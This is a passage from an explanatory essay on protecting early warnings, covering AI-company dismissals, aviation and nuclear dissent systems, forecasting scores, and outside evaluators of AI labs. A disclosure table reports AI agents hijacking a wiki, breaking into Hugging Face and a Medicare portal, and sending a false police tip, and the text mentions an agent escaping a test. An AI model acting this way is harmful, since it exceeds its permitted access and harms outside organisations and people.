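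Both accounts could also be partly true. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the design is both a trade secret and a reason for concern. A researcher who wants outside experts to assess the danger may have to describe some of the design. Even if a company punishes only leaks and has no wish to suppress criticism, it could still deter warnings that depend on confidential details.

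In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to his account, summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, he had earlier warned in a memo that the company's secrets were poorly protected against espionage, and the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it with the board.

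On the cost test, the 2026 dismissals are about as strong as Carmen Segarra's case at the New York Fed. OpenAI fired people known for pressing safety concerns, but the reason it gave could justify firing them on its own. The most useful missing evidence is how OpenAI treats staff who mishandle similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers' account becomes much more likely if the company usually gives such staff a warning, while OpenAI's account becomes much more likely if it usually fires them.

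Their former colleagues have to decide what to do without that evidence. An employee who thinks there is a 30% chance that the three lost their jobs for talking to outside evaluators may reasonably avoid evaluators, even though OpenAI's explanation is more likely to be true. Such an employee probably has little legal protection. Nolan quotes a legal expert who knows of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups.

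Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer questions about what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Balesni had feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but in mid-November OpenAI announced an agreement that gave METR a continuing role.

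### Incidents that companies disclosed late

If staff hid bad news to protect their careers, companies would learn of incidents late and disclose them even later. In 2026, AI companies did disclose several incidents late, but the delays could have arisen at different points between the incident and its disclosure.

| Incident | What is known about the delay |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents hijack a German wiki | OpenAI reportedly knew for months, but disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it |
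| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | The breach was in June, and the Australian government learned of it in September |
| Anthropic's Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | The tip was in July, and it took about two months for Anthropic to detect and report it |

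The silence in the German case seems to reflect the company's interests. If OpenAI knew about the incident for months, someone had noticed it and told others, so one engineer's fear probably doesn't explain the silence. Nolan reports that OpenAI has conceded it needs clearer disclosure standards. Unclear standards could delay even people who want to be open, but they also make it easier to put off an embarrassing announcement.

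Late detection is a likelier explanation for some of the others. OpenAI spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations affected, which suggests that it hadn't noticed all the incidents when they happened. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) likewise describes a review of past actions by Anthropic's models. The police called the delay over the false tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported, although they had received the tip as spam and it did little harm.

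Altman said of OpenAI's delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Koch and two co-authors argue that AI companies under voluntary rules share what they want and hide the rest. Each of the three has worked at an AI company or helps whistleblowers, so they have reasons to favour outside oversight, but the German case supports their argument.

No published evidence ties any of these delays to an individual's career. Workers in Sloof and colleagues' experiments hid their mistakes, and an engineer who had misconfigured a test might well hesitate to report that an agent had escaped from it. To find out whether this happened, investigators would need to know when an employee first saw the problem, when a manager and then executives heard about it, and when the company told the victim. A long gap before a manager heard would suggest fear or inattention, while a long gap between executives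 hearing and the company telling the victim would suggest a decision by the company.

### What anonymous surveys could add

Nobody seems to have published an anonymous survey, with a known response rate, on whether AI company staff have withheld or softened warnings. The 500 AI researchers in the *Crying Wolf* studies didn't necessarily work for these companies, and their warnings were hypothetical.

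For a 2024 report to the US State Department, the consultancy Gladstone AI asked some people at AI companies to estimate, in confidence, the chance that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects that year. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, according to CNN. These are high numbers for a single year, and they suggest that some insiders were privately very worried. But Gladstone AI called the estimates informal and probably biased, and people who agree to talk to a consultancy about catastrophic risk are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

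A proper survey would be difficult because the relevant teams are small. Suppose a company has 60 safety staff, 30 of them reply, and 12 say they have softened a warning out of fear. That is 40% of those who replied, but the true share of the team could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Staff whose employer has inspected colleagues' phones may also doubt any promise of anonymity. An outside organisation that surveyed several companies at once could protect respondents better and would avoid identifying anyone by their team.

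### Are AI researchers afraid of looking foolish?

An older explanation attributes silence more to embarrassment than to employers. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with an experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Three-quarters of people reported the smoke when they were alone, but only a tenth did when two actors sat beside them and ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes reacting socially acceptable. He thought signs that AGI was close would always be open to dispute, so AI researchers would keep looking at their calm colleagues and nobody would want to risk seeming foolish by reacting first.

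Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, disputed the fire alarm framing in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She agreed that groups can inhibit people from showing concern, but thought people could overcome this without a single decisive alarm. Each new piece of evidence, or each respected person who speaks, can make concern a little more acceptable.

Events since then mostly support Grace's view. In March 2023, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That month Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, announced that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the risks. By July 2026, over a thousand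 AI company employees had called for a slowdown.

Yudkowsky may still have been right about 2017. If most researchers were waiting for others to speak first, a few respected people could have set off a cascade by speaking, as in Caviola and colleagues' simulation. Each warning also came with stronger evidence, from chatbots that could write fluently to agents that broke into a real company, so we can't tell how much of the change came from less fear of ridicule. Yudkowsky was writing about whether people would act, and many of those who signed these statements went on building more capable models.

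By 2024, current staff seem to have had more to fear from their employers than from ridicule. Famous scientists and OpenAI's chief executive had already called AI a possible threat to humanity, so the anonymous signers of the "right to warn" letter were unlikely to look foolish for saying the same, but they could have lost their jobs for criticising OpenAI.

Some people who warned about AI have done well. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, for work done decades earlier. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, and Aschenbrenner wrote a popular series of essays and started an investment fund. These are well-known cases, so they are weak evidence of a typical employee's prospects. But a researcher who expects to find an audience after resigning has less reason to keep quiet, and perhaps some reason to exaggerate the danger.

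A good reputation outside a company also does not guarantee an employee's job within it. The woman who coined the term "pacing" was out of a job less than three months after more than a thousand people signed a call for it in July 2026.

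## Protections for dissent that have been tried, and their results

An employer can say it doesn't punish people for raising concerns, as OpenAI did after dismissing three researchers, but staff have little way to check. Some institutions have gone further and changed who receives a warning, who has to answer it, or how they evaluate the person who raises it. Several did so after a disaster, and few collected good data on whether the changes helped.

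### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

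The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in May 1975 and handed it to NASA the following April. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the agency recognised that this role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has no such powers. Its analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter, return the part of the form with the name on it as proof of filing, and destroy the original.

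The FAA also gives people a reason to report. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, someone who breaks an aviation rule escapes a fine or suspension if she reports the incident to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it can't involve a crime, an accident or a sign that she is unfit for the job. She must also have had no violation on her record for five years. The FAA can still find that she broke the rule.

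The Aviation Safety Reporting System influences the decision to speak up by making silence riskier than reporting for a pilot who has made a mistake. It received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of that growth must come from other causes, such as heavier air traffic and online forms. Many reporters are probably more interested in immunity than in safety, but their reports are still useful.

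By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Some alerts have led to simple repairs. After one about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted "X" and move it. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and its *ASRS Database Online* notes that the agency doesn't verify the reports. NASA also concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Staffing may be another weakness. The system's director once told InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 and about ten part-time experts reviewed all the reports.

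People can also report a danger for years without anyone removing it. Pilots had used the reporting system to describe close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport long before January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, counted 85 occasions in roughly the previous three years when a helicopter and an airliner came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

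This kind of reporting suits small, frequent events. A pilot describes something that happened and doesn't have to defend an estimate of what might happen next. Ines could report her seepage readings the same way, and an analyst who saw everyone's reports might notice that three dams of the same design had the same problem. Her 15% estimate would be harder to submit confidentially, because her colleagues would know who made it.

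### The right to a written answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its differing professional opinion process in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. An employee or contractor who disagrees with an established position can ask for a formal review. A panel, normally of three people, studies the issue and reports to a senior manager, who decides. Panel members come from outside the chain of command where possible, and one is supposed to come from a list the dissenter supplies. Employees can appeal to the agency's most senior career official.

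Since 2006, a separate "non-concurrence" process has let staff object to a document before managers sign it, so they can challenge edits that dilute a warning. If Ines's reviewers had cut her "15% chance of a breach", she could have objected in writing while they could still restore it.

According to *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, staff filed almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year from 2010 to 2018. That is very few for an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. But Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, points out that the numbers can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Staff may file fewer objections because they are afraid or because their managers already listen.

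Some objections lead to changes in policy. In 2019 an employee's objection about reactor fuel failed at first, but on appeal it led the NRC to clarify its policies. But the process is slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days instead of the recommended 120, so it would be of little use to someone warning about a risk a month away. Harrison found that dissenters mostly complained about how well the processes worked, while the managers who decided cases mostly objected to the time they took.

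The NRC has published more than most agencies about what happens to dissenters, but the results point in different directions.

| Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|
| Nine of the 12 people who had filed a differing professional opinion and still worked at the NRC (reported in 2014) | All nine said managers heard their views, seven said the process improved the decision, and six had received an award |
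| Staff who had filed non-concurrences (2013) | 75% reported a worse performance review, 63% exclusion from work activities, and 25% being passed over for promotion |
| All NRC staff (2015) | 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation |
| People who had filed a differing professional opinion (2016) | 100% reported negative consequences |

The first row comes from the NRC (2014) itself and excludes everyone who had left the agency, including anyone who left because of how managers treated them. The last row is even weaker evidence. POGO presents it as a troubling finding, but Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, notes that every answer in that survey was either 0% or 100%, so one person may have given them all. Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists and was a critic of the NRC, so he had no reason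 to play the figure down.

The non-concurrence figures are more worrying. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) also reports that the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about bad reviews. Non-concurrence may cause more resentment because it can hold up a document that the dissenter's own boss wants to sign, but with so few respondents the difference could also be due to chance. A later internal study, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that fear of reprisal may keep employees quiet but that the data didn't conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive.

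In the survey the NRC described in 2014, 18% of all staff worried that using the differing professional opinion process could hurt their careers, and another 46% were unsure. The 46% may matter more, because someone unsure of the consequences has good reason to wait for a colleague to try the process first.

Written objections also leave dated evidence of what staff believed, which is needed for the belief and gap tests. On 18 September 2026, two senior members of Congress wrote to the NRC to request every non-concurrence and differing professional opinion about its current overhaul of 47 regulations (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). If the agency hands them over, outsiders can compare staff concerns with the final rules. But some employees may write more cautiously if they expect politicians to read their objections.

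### Writing directly to the secretary of state

The State Department's Dissent Channel dates from the Vietnam War. A diplomat can use it to send a message to the secretary of state's policy planning staff without an ambassador editing or blocking it. The department promises in its rules to protect the sender from what an older manual called "any penalty, reprisal, or recrimination". The planning staff usually reply within 60 days, but unlike the NRC, they don't have to investigate or settle the dispute.

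Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the State Department's Dissent Channel over the period that The Foreign Service Journal (2023) examined, with a record 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that classification makes the messages hard to count, and it makes their results even harder to judge. The Foreign Service Journal, which the diplomats' professional association publishes, says the messages influence policy. But several former diplomats told the Project On Government Oversight that replies may simply restate the existing position.

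There are at least two confirmed cases of retaliation. In 1978 a department board found that an ambassador had retaliated against Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Australia, who had been pushed into retirement. In the 1990s the inspector general confirmed that the ambassador to Ireland had retaliated against two subordinates who opposed a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin. The ambassador to Ireland received a formal reprimand, but both ambassadors kept their posts. Subtler penalties are harder to prove. Diplomats who don't win promotion in time have to leave the service, so a slightly less favourable review could end a career without anyone mentioning the dissent.

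The clearest early warning sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel came from Kabul. Twenty-three members of the US embassy staff warned on 13 July 2021 that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up evacuations. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, told Congress that he had read the message and that it hadn't predicted a collapse before the Americans left. The warning reached the top of the department a month ahead, but even the staff who sent it had underestimated the danger. It is unclear how much the message sped up the evacuation.

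Large groups have used the channel for protection. In 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said dissenters should "get with the program or they can go", but the message's main author told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her. She believed one other person had suffered for it.

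In 2025 diplomats used the channel to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting congressional inquiries, but the government closed the agency. That December the American Foreign Service Association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025) said that speaking truth to power was becoming "an occupational hazard". A rule against reprisal does little to reassure staff who don't trust the people enforcing it.

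### Critics who disagree on orders

Israeli military intelligence didn't expect the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, partly because its leaders were convinced that Egypt wouldn't fight until it had better weapons. Afterwards it set up a small department to challenge its own assessments, nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra* (Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely"). Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the intelligence research division, wrote in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007) that experienced officers there criticised other departments' work and sent papers arguing against it directly to the director of military intelligence and other decision-makers.

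Assigning an officer to disagree affects how warnings are reviewed, and it challenges the shared assumptions that may stop anyone from thinking of a warning. It also removes most of the career risk of disagreeing, since nobody can call the officer disloyal for doing her job.

An assigned critic is more useful if she is free to agree, because an objection she has to make carries less information. Suppose that 10% of an agency's assessments are wrong. If the critic must object to every assessment, an objection leaves the chance of an error at 10%, and the director learns something only if he studies her arguments. If she can choose, and objects to 60% of the wrong assessments and 10% of the sound ones, an objection raises the chance of an error to 40%.

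Listeners may also take a sincere opponent more seriously than one playing a part. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people came up with more original ideas after facing someone who really disagreed with them than after facing someone assigned to disagree. This was a laboratory study with nothing at stake, but it gives some reason to doubt that an institution can replace real dissenters with official ones.

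The Israeli department still existed when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. According to Israeli press reports, its head had written papers in the preceding weeks that challenged the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred from starting a war. His superiors didn't change their assessment. If the reports are right, the department produced dissent as intended, but the people it had to convince didn't believe it.

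A dissenter who believed her own warning fared no better than the department assigned to criticize intelligence assessments. *The New York Times* reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit noticed that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan that Israel had obtained. A colonel praised her work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Judging the critics' department fairly would require knowing how many other papers it wrote in 50 years and how often the opposing view it argued turned out to be right. If anyone has compiled that record, it is secret.

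### Reviewers outside the chain of command

The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001, after many people criticised its handling of the Asian financial crisis. The office reviews the Fund's work after the event, so it can affect only later warnings. Its evaluators rely on IMF staff for documents and comments.

That reliance may have weakened one of its first evaluations, which covered the crises in Indonesia, Korea and Brazil. A member of the team wrote for the Lowy Institute that IMF staff sent "voluminous rebuttals", and that the office rewrote the draft in response, leaving the published version too bland to teach the Fund much. This account suggests that criticism was diluted inside a body created to prevent that, but it is one participant's recollection, and some of the rebuttals may have corrected real mistakes.

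The office later grew bolder, and its 2011 report on the run-up to the financial crisis was blunt. But it still had trouble getting access to information. In its 2016 report on the IMF's lending to Greece, it complained that the Fund had withheld important material about its decisions. Christine Lagarde, then the IMF's managing director, said "not many organizations would tolerate" such an office.

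In 2011, the evaluators proposed a risk assessment unit that would report directly to the Fund's management and study unlikely but severe dangers. This would have given some economists a reason to look for trouble and a way around the usual review. The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2012) says that the executive board, which represents member governments, didn't support the unit because it overlapped with other recent initiatives, including a regular "early warning exercise".

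The IMF promised more discussion of risks in its forecasts and country reports, possibly with a table of risks in each report. It also assigned a financial expert to every team covering a country with an important financial sector. These measures address gaps in expertise better than fear of dissenting, because the economist who fills in the table still answers to the same managers and negotiates with the same government. A compulsory table may also encourage staff to list risks only to protect themselves from blame. In a staff survey that more than 2,000 people had answered by January 2011, fewer than half thought the IMF was good at creating an environment where staff could challenge traditional ways of doing things.

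Accident investigators face a similar conflict, because the regulator may be partly to blame for a crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board originally belonged to the same department as the FAA. In 1974 Congress passed a law removing it from that department, on the grounds that investigators must be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies.

The board can only recommend changes, however. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the pilots managed to land. The board recommended changing the door's lock and adding vents to protect the floor. The FAA didn't order the changes and accepted the manufacturer's informal promise to modify the doors. In March 1974, almost two years after the board's specific public warning, a DC-10 whose door had not been properly modified crashed near Paris, killing all 346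 people on board. Making the board more independent would not have saved them unless the FAA had also been obliged to act.

### Forecasts inside government

Agencies can also ask staff to estimate the probability of future events and later check who was right. In a prediction market, participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate. In a forecasting tournament, participants state probabilities and are scored on accuracy. Both methods record what people believe before anyone edits it. If an agency also hides the forecasters' names, a junior analyst can disagree with her boss without confronting him.

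US intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for their staff from 2010 to 2020. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared it with ordinary intelligence reports on the same questions. The reports rarely gave numbers, so analysts estimated what probability each one implied. The market was more accurate. Part of the reports' disadvantage may come from their vague wording, which is also a problem for policymakers who have to act on them.

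In a public forecasting tournament that the intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and Mellers's team of volunteers was reportedly about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. Leech and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, point out that the analysts' forecasts came from a classified prediction market and that the two groups' forecasts were combined in different ways. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how the forecasts were combined rather than the volunteers' judgement.

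Scoring forecasts can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single report. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The forecasts were very good, but the analysts tended to be less confident than their record justified, especially on questions that mattered more for policy. This could reflect hedging or sincere caution about important subjects. Anonymous forecasts on the same questions would help to distinguish the two.

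Despite their accuracy, these projects have often been hard to sustain. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism. For *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2023) interviewed national security professionals about why the US agencies never made such forecasts part of their regular reporting. The main reasons were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do. Britain started its own internal tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. Within a year about 1,300 people had made more than 10,000 forecasts.

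### What an honest 5% earns

Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ines believes there is a 5% chance of a dam failing this year.

| Probability she states | Score if the dam holds (95%) | Score if it fails (5%) | Average score she should expect |
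|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whatever she believes, answering honestly gives her the best average score, because a false answer adds a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her answer and her belief. If she believes the chance is 5%, saying 50% adds about 0.2 (0.45 squared), while saying 0% adds 0.0025 (0.05 squared).

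The score therefore penalizes wild exaggeration much more than false reassurance about a small risk. In any one year, a colleague who says 0% also has a 95% chance of scoring better than Ines. If both make 20 such forecasts about unrelated dams, Ines will score better only if at least one dam fails, and there is a 36% chance that none does. After 100 forecasts, the colleague still has a 12% chance of the better score.

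A logarithmic score deals with part of the problem, because anyone who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. But her colleague could avoid that by saying 0.1%, and feedback would still be scarce. Neither rule accounts for the stakes, so an analyst loses as much for misjudging a 5% risk of a late report as for misjudging a 5% risk of a flood.

How an agency uses the scores also matters. If it promotes whoever had the best score last year, Ines should say 0%, since that will probably win. If it pays her a small bonus proportional to her average score, she does best by reporting her true estimate, as long as nothing else is at stake. But trouble with her boss could easily outweigh the 0.0025 she gains by being honest. Agencies can get more feedback by asking about events that happen more often, such as whether seepage will pass a certain level by June, and by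 combining scores for hundreds of small risks. Someone who is good at forecasting seepage may still be bad at forecasting breaches, but her record would provide some evidence of her skill.

### How strong the evidence is

| Device | Evidence that it brings out what staff know | Evidence that it prevents harm |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential aviation reporting | Strong: millions of reports | Moderate: many hazards fixed, but no count of accidents avoided |
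| NRC dissent processes | Moderate: few users, but documented changes | Weak |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Moderate: few and mostly secret messages, but at least one timely warning | Weak |
| Assigned critics | Weak: mostly one secret record and laboratory studies | Weak: apparently ignored in 2023 |
| Independent reviewers | Strong after the event, weaker before it | Mixed: depends on whether others must act |
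| Scored forecasting | Strong for common events within a few years, weak for rare disasters | Weak: policymakers made little use of it |

Confidential reporting has the best record overall, but aviation is an unusually favourable setting for it. Near misses are frequent, pilots have a personal reason to report them, and the hazard can sometimes be fixed with new paint. Scored forecasting is the only one of these measures that researchers have tested directly against the usual way of doing the same job.

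The evidence on whether any of these measures protects careers is poor. The best comes from the NRC's surveys, which cover a handful of people who chose to dissent and then chose to reply. A much better test, which no agency seems to have tried, would be to introduce a dissent process in a randomly chosen half of a large agency's offices and compare promotions and recorded objections with the other half five years later.

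## How an AI safety institute could protect early warnings

Most of these protections came after an agency had settled into its habits, and often after a disaster. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks, date only from late 2023, so governments could still build the protections in early. But because the institutes are so new, a minister can also rename one, cut its budget or replace its director without much resistance.

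### The institutes in late 2026

The British, American and European bodies differ most in whether an AI company can refuse them access.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the technology department, with no founding statute | Part of the Commerce Department, with no founding statute | Commission decision of 2024, with powers from the AI Act |
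| Who chooses and removes the head | The department, under civil service rules | The administration | The European Commission |
| Yearly budget | About $80 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
| Who controls publication | The institute and its department, within agreements with companies | The Commerce Department | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
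| Limits on the next job | Possible conditions for up to two years | Limits on lobbying former colleagues | Staff must declare new jobs for two years, and the Commission can object |

The American centre recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets about one-eighth as much money as its British counterpart (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that the head of the centre's parent agency took over as acting director.

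The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, took over the White House's AI portfolio and a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

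Anyone running the centre now has a clear reason not to annoy the administration. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others think that working closely with the White House could bring it more money and attention. So far there is evidence that reports are missing, but not that any were softened. The office is tiny and has no permanent head, so it may just have had trouble finishing its work. The former officials asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions, which is evidence of fear but doesn't show that fear changed any finding.

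The British institute has more money, but it depends on companies' goodwill. A company might respond to a harsh report by denying it early access to the next model, so its managers face the choice in Morris's model between an honest warning now and influence later. Its analysts may also want to work for the companies they test, which pay far more than the civil service. People have moved in both directions. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist, and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. Nobody has shown that hopes of a job changed a finding at either institute. Such hopes could also encourage analysts to report flaws, since a company might want to hire whoever found the worst flaw in its model.

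The EU AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. If a company withholds access to such a model, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists, who can send the office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. This is the closest any of the three systems comes to a legal channel for early warnings, although the wording is better suited to reporting a known flaw than a puzzling test result. The Commission could also face political pressure, because it negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The powers are too new to have much of a record.

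Japan and Canada set up similar institutes in 2024. South Korea also has one, which has a legal basis in the country's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

AI companies also let some non-government organisations examine their models or practices. The best known of these is METR, which has worked on Anthropic's models under several sets of terms. In September, METR (2026) described an unpaid evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, for which Anthropic could review and edit the summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on a single company document. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

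Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff now have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

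METR's largest project at Anthropic tried to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and holding about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

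Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

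The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private writing, which outsiders can rarely do. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

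A small rewording can hide a lot of uncertainty when an estimate is near a threshold. If a company's best estimate is 1.97 with a standard error of 0.3, there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's own probability was presumably lower, because it suspected its estimate was too high, but the public wording didn't indicate any doubt.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

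This is the clearest documented case of softening by any of the organisations described here. It passes the gap test, though the difference is only a few words. It does not clearly pass the cost test, because no evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic feared for their job. The company's commercial interests or an editor's wish for a simple sentence could explain the difference equally well.

### Access that a company can withdraw

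In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and dispute resolution. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

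NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion but also praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

The terms vary even within the pilot. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

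Apollo used that right within three weeks. Its head of research said that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, the restriction could prevent it from determining whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026). Apollo could complain, but it could not compel OpenAI to give it more access.

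An evaluator that depends on a company's consent has something like a career concern. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR took no payment for the project on research speed but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

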